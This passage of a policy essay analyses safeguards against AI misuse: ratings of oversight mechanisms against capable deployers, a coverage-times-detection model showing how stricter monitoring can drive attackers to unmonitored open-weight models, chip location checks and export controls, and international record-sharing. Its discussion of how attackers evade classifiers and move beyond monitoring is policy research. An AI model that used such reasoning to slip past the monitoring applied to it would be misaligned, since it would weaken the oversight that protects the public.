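|---|---|---|---|
| A user of the model | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| A deployer, which runs the model for others | 9 | 2 | 0 |

A highly capable deployer, such as a government, can run a model on its own machines, where no outside company counts tokens, filters answers or suspends accounts. Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against such a deployer and three partly effective: attestation by protected hardware, cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions, and rate limits. The first two rely on secret keys that are hard to forge, though a government might steal them. The rating for rate limits looks generous. Ansari reasons that a deployer must go through a platform to reach commercial scale, but a government with its own data centres can do without one.

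The ratings depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one step on the other two. On a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, this scores 0.74 if small disagreements count for less and 0.53 if they do not. Nobody else checked the ratings of how well the mechanisms hold up against adversaries. Ansari also searched the companies' documents for keywords instead of reading them in full, and did not rate open-weight models that people run themselves. The result for governments is still convincing because it follows from their ability to own the machines.

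Ansari also judged that a cloud marketplace could use ten of the mechanisms as a main tool, a national regulator seven, countries acting together five, and an industry that regulates itself only one. Marketplaces can use the most because they handle every request to every model they host and can add safeguards to the developer's own. An honest marketplace can therefore strengthen monitoring, which a dishonest reseller would weaken. Google, for example, runs a separate classifier for child sexual abuse material on images that its cloud customers send to Claude.

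Output filtering means something different at each of the four companies. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Anthropic runs its own, OpenAI offers a free service that customers must choose to call, and Google lets customers set thresholds for several kinds of harm. A useful regulation requiring all four to filter outputs would have to specify what the filter must catch and who may turn it off.

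### When stricter monitoring stops fewer attacks

A simple model shows how better detection can backfire:

share of attempts stopped = coverage × detection × timely response

*Coverage* is the share of harmful attempts that pass through a monitored company. *Detection* is the share of those that the company notices, and *timely response* is the share of the noticed attempts that it stops before they do harm. Suppose the three figures are 70%, 60% and 80%. Monitoring then stops

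0.70 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.336,

or about 34% of attempts. Now suppose stricter monitoring raises detection to 80%, but so many attackers leave that coverage falls to 40%. The share stopped is

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.256,

or about 26%. The company catches a larger share of the attackers who remain, but monitoring as a whole stops fewer attacks.

With these figures, the stricter policy stops more attacks only if coverage stays above 52.5%, which means losing less than a quarter of the attackers it used to cover. Nobody knows the real figures, but a developer could still watch for signs that coverage is falling, such as a sudden drop in flagged requests after it tightens its rules. However, attackers who had only learned to avoid the classifier would cause the same drop.

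The model includes only harmful attempts, so a hospital that leaves to protect its patients' privacy does not directly change the result. But such customers may move to hosts that monitor less and help those hosts grow, which is another drawback of strict checks that often stop honest people.

### Displaced users may have weaker models

The share of attacks stopped can be misleading, because an attacker who leaves a monitored company may have to use a worse model. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and succeed in half of those that a monitored company fails to stop. The table compares two possible success rates for attackers who use an unmonitored open-weight model.

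| | Looser monitoring | Stricter monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts through monitored companies | 700 | 400 |
| Stopped | 336 | 256 |
| Continue with a monitored company's model | 364 | 144 |
| Use an unmonitored model | 300 | 600 |
| Successful attacks if 20% of unmonitored attempts succeed | 242 | 192 |
| Successful attacks if 50% of unmonitored attempts succeed | 332 | 372 |

If the unmonitored model is much weaker, stricter monitoring reduces the number of successful attacks even though it stops fewer attempts. If the two models are equally useful to attackers, stricter monitoring increases the number of successful attacks. The number stays the same when the unmonitored model succeeds about 73% as often as the monitored one.

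How often switching to an open-weight model succeeds depends on the task. An open-weight model may write a scam email or exploit an old flaw just as well as the latest closed model, in which case an attacker loses nothing by switching. If only the newest models can carry out an attack, the attacker would have to wait months for an open model that can. A volunteer network would not help much, since it runs the largest models at about one token a second. Developers therefore have a good reason to apply their strictest checks to abilities that open models do not yet have, and to relax those checks as open models catch up.

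This calculation leaves out the records that investigators lose when an attacker moves to a private copy of a model. The stricter policy could therefore reduce successful attacks but make the remaining ones harder to solve.

### How abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why chokepoints keep some value even though no ability stays exclusive. They describe a model's performance, p, as

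p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)),

where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training. The function f<sub>h</sub> gives the number of operations that money buys, and f<sub>a</sub> gives the performance those operations produce. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

This has two consequences. The *access effect* is that the same performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model each year, which helps the largest investors too.

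Ansari reports that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and Pilz and colleagues found that computing power per dollar doubled every two years for earlier chips. If both trends hold, the cost of reaching a given ability falls 18-fold every two years.

| Years from now | Cost of training a model with the same ability | Who could newly afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | A leading developer |
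| 2 | $56 million | A smaller company with $60 million |
| 4 | $3.1 million | A research group with $3.5 million |
| 6 | $170,000 | An individual with $200,000 |

By the time the smaller company can train this model, the leading developer can get for $1 billion what would have cost $18 billion at the start, so the leader is still likely to discover the next dangerous ability first. Leaders can widen the gap by spending more and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, spent about $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

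If the worst dangers appear first in the largest training runs, a regulator that watches a few developers and their compute providers will usually see them first. To follow only the leading developers, it has to raise its compute threshold as the frontier advances. Tracking everyone who can build a model with a particular ability instead requires lowering the threshold over time and watching more people every year.

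The leaders' advantage matters less for tasks with a performance ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing, and everyone else catches up. The same would happen with any crime that a moderately good model can carry out perfectly.

Some dangerous models may also need little computation from the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in about three days. A compute provider would have no reason to notice such a small job, although related tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

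The cost table describes people who train their own models. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, these people can skip the six-year wait, because they need only enough hardware to run the model. Pilz and colleagues recognised this in 2023, with the open model Llama 2 in mind.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on chokepoints. Better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market, it says, have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint, and people will get around any single point of control. Smaller models also become more valuable as people adapt them to specific jobs, even if more capable models exist. A criminal only needs a model that can beat the victim's defences, so a weaker model can still threaten a bank with an unrepaired flaw.

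A temporary lead still has value if defenders use it. A better model can help a bank find a flaw before attackers do, and the bank can then repair it. Chatham House's argument is decisive against a policy that assumes dangerous abilities will stay behind a gateway, but much weaker against one that expects them to spread and prepares for that.

### Using the lag to build defences

The *critical period* is Pilz and colleagues' term for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people. During that time, a developer can give its model to the makers of important software, who can repair flaws before a weaker model finds them.

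A few months may or may not be enough time to repair the flaws a new model finds. Suppose a new closed model finds 1,000 serious flaws, and an open-weight model will be able to find them 120 days later. If programmers repair ten a day, they finish in 100 days. If they repair five a day, 400 flaws remain when the open model arrives. If the faster team has to wait 30 days for access, it will have repaired only 900 by then. The June 12 order kept Mythos 5 from every customer for two weeks, which is more than a tenth of a four-month lag. Users must also install the repairs, which can take months more.

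Defenders can lose time if a developer doesn't discover its model's dangerous capabilities until customers are already using it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require thorough testing and to learn the results early. They also advise developers to give researchers structured access to advanced models instead of publishing the parameters.

The lead is least useful where attack is much easier than defence. A very good protein model may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model helped to design. For such dangers, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. Those controls create a chokepoint outside AI that still works after the model has spread. A software attack needs no comparable physical ingredient except a computer.

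A pause in development would not stop the spread either. Pilz and colleagues think developers could pause together if a model proved too dangerous, but only while few others could build such a model. As training became cheaper, more people could build it, and enforcing the pause would require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power. If leading developers slowed down to make their models safe and others did not, the lead that was supposed to help defenders would also shrink.

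### Controls in chips

Every way around a gateway still requires chips, whether a developer replaces some training with longer inference or a customer leaves Claude for an open-weight model. Ansari argues that controls in the hardware therefore become more important as other controls become easier to avoid.

Governments would first have to know where the chips are. By one estimate, over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University). The figure is very uncertain because it depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) identified several likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

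Feldgoise and two colleagues compared five ways to check a chip's location. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and *ping-based* checks met all four criteria. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

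If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make the signal travel faster. The chip must sign its reply with a secret key so that another computer near the server cannot reply in its place.

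In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. But a chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond to a ping, and the missing response does not show whether someone has stolen the chip or is repairing it. Feldgoise would use inspections to follow up on such cases.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is practical. In an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, had called the requirement "potentially infeasible".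 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that a software-only version seems feasible and fairly cheap.

A more basic objection is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was studying how Chinese AI companies legally rent chips overseas. Location checks would not affect those rentals and KYC checks do not find smuggled chips, so a government that wants to control both rentals and smuggling needs both kinds of check.

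The Chip Security Act would require some such mechanism on exported advanced American chips. A House committee passed it in March 2026, and in November Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and could choose inspections, company statements or ping-based checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because advance notice would give the owner time to borrow chips to replace the missing ones.

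The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extremely limited resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location checks could help it decide where to look, but someone would still have to visit warehouses, question buyers and bring cases. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls built into chips can replace this kind of enforcement, and whether foreign buyers would continue to trust American technology.

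Trust would suffer more if chips could be controlled remotely as well as report their location. Ansari's list of hardware controls includes off-switches and ways to slow chips down remotely. These could stop a dangerous model even in a data centre whose owner refused to cooperate, but they would also let another government, or a hacker who stole the right key, shut down a hospital's computers. Many countries would probably pay more for chips without an off-switch, which would help fund alternative suppliers and weaken this chokepoint.

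New requirements also take years to have much effect. They would not affect chips already in use unless the owners installed new software, which someone planning a crime has no reason to do.

### International agreement and shared records

Heim and colleagues think that oversight of compute providers will succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. In the model of coverage and detection, an agreement works by keeping coverage up when monitoring becomes stricter. If common rules held coverage at 60% instead of 40%, stricter monitoring would stop

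0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.384,

or about 38% of attempts, which is more than the looser policy stopped.

Countries acting together can also do things that one country cannot, such as run a shared authority to check cryptographic evidence from data centres or jointly monitor requests that cross borders (Ansari). A request may come from one country, pass through a company based in a second and run on chips in a third, so no single regulator sees the whole path. Countries with few data centres have a reason to join, because they have little influence over how developers train models but can set rules for how people use them.

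The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Ansari notes that its system grew over thirty years and now covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Governments review one another's compliance, and their financial intelligence units cooperate through the Egmont Group. Ansari credits this coordination with sustaining the system despite cryptocurrency and informal money transfers. But banks still intercept very little criminal money. An AI agreement that took thirty years to develop would also come far too late for most of the dangers it was meant to address.

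Another objection is that the governments most likely to misuse AI have the least reason to sign an agreement, or to comply if they do. This is a serious problem for a treaty limiting what governments themselves may build, at least until inspectors can verify compliance. It is less of a problem for an agreement against ordinary crime, because a government that wants better AI than its rivals may still want to stop criminals from using AI to rob its banks. Such an agreement could start with the countries that host most AI chips, and would be useful even if some countries did not join.

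Sharing records needs less diplomacy and could start sooner. IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry of each chip's owner and approved location. An inspector could then investigate when a chip responded from the wrong place or stopped responding. Compute providers could use similar records to find a training run that a customer had split among several providers, and AI developers could warn one another about accounts involved in an attack. A warning could spread one company's mistake to all the others, so each company should check the evidence before it suspends anyone.

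Companies may hesitate to report their own failures if the reports could be used against them in court. Aviation deals with this by separating safety reports from legal liability and having independent bodies investigate accidents. Drug regulators run their own systems for reporting side effects, so they don't rely entirely on manufacturers. Ansari thinks AI regulation could borrow from both. A cloud company or hospital that saw an AI agent behave dangerously could then report it directly to a regulator, which could warn other users without waiting for the developer to admit a fault.
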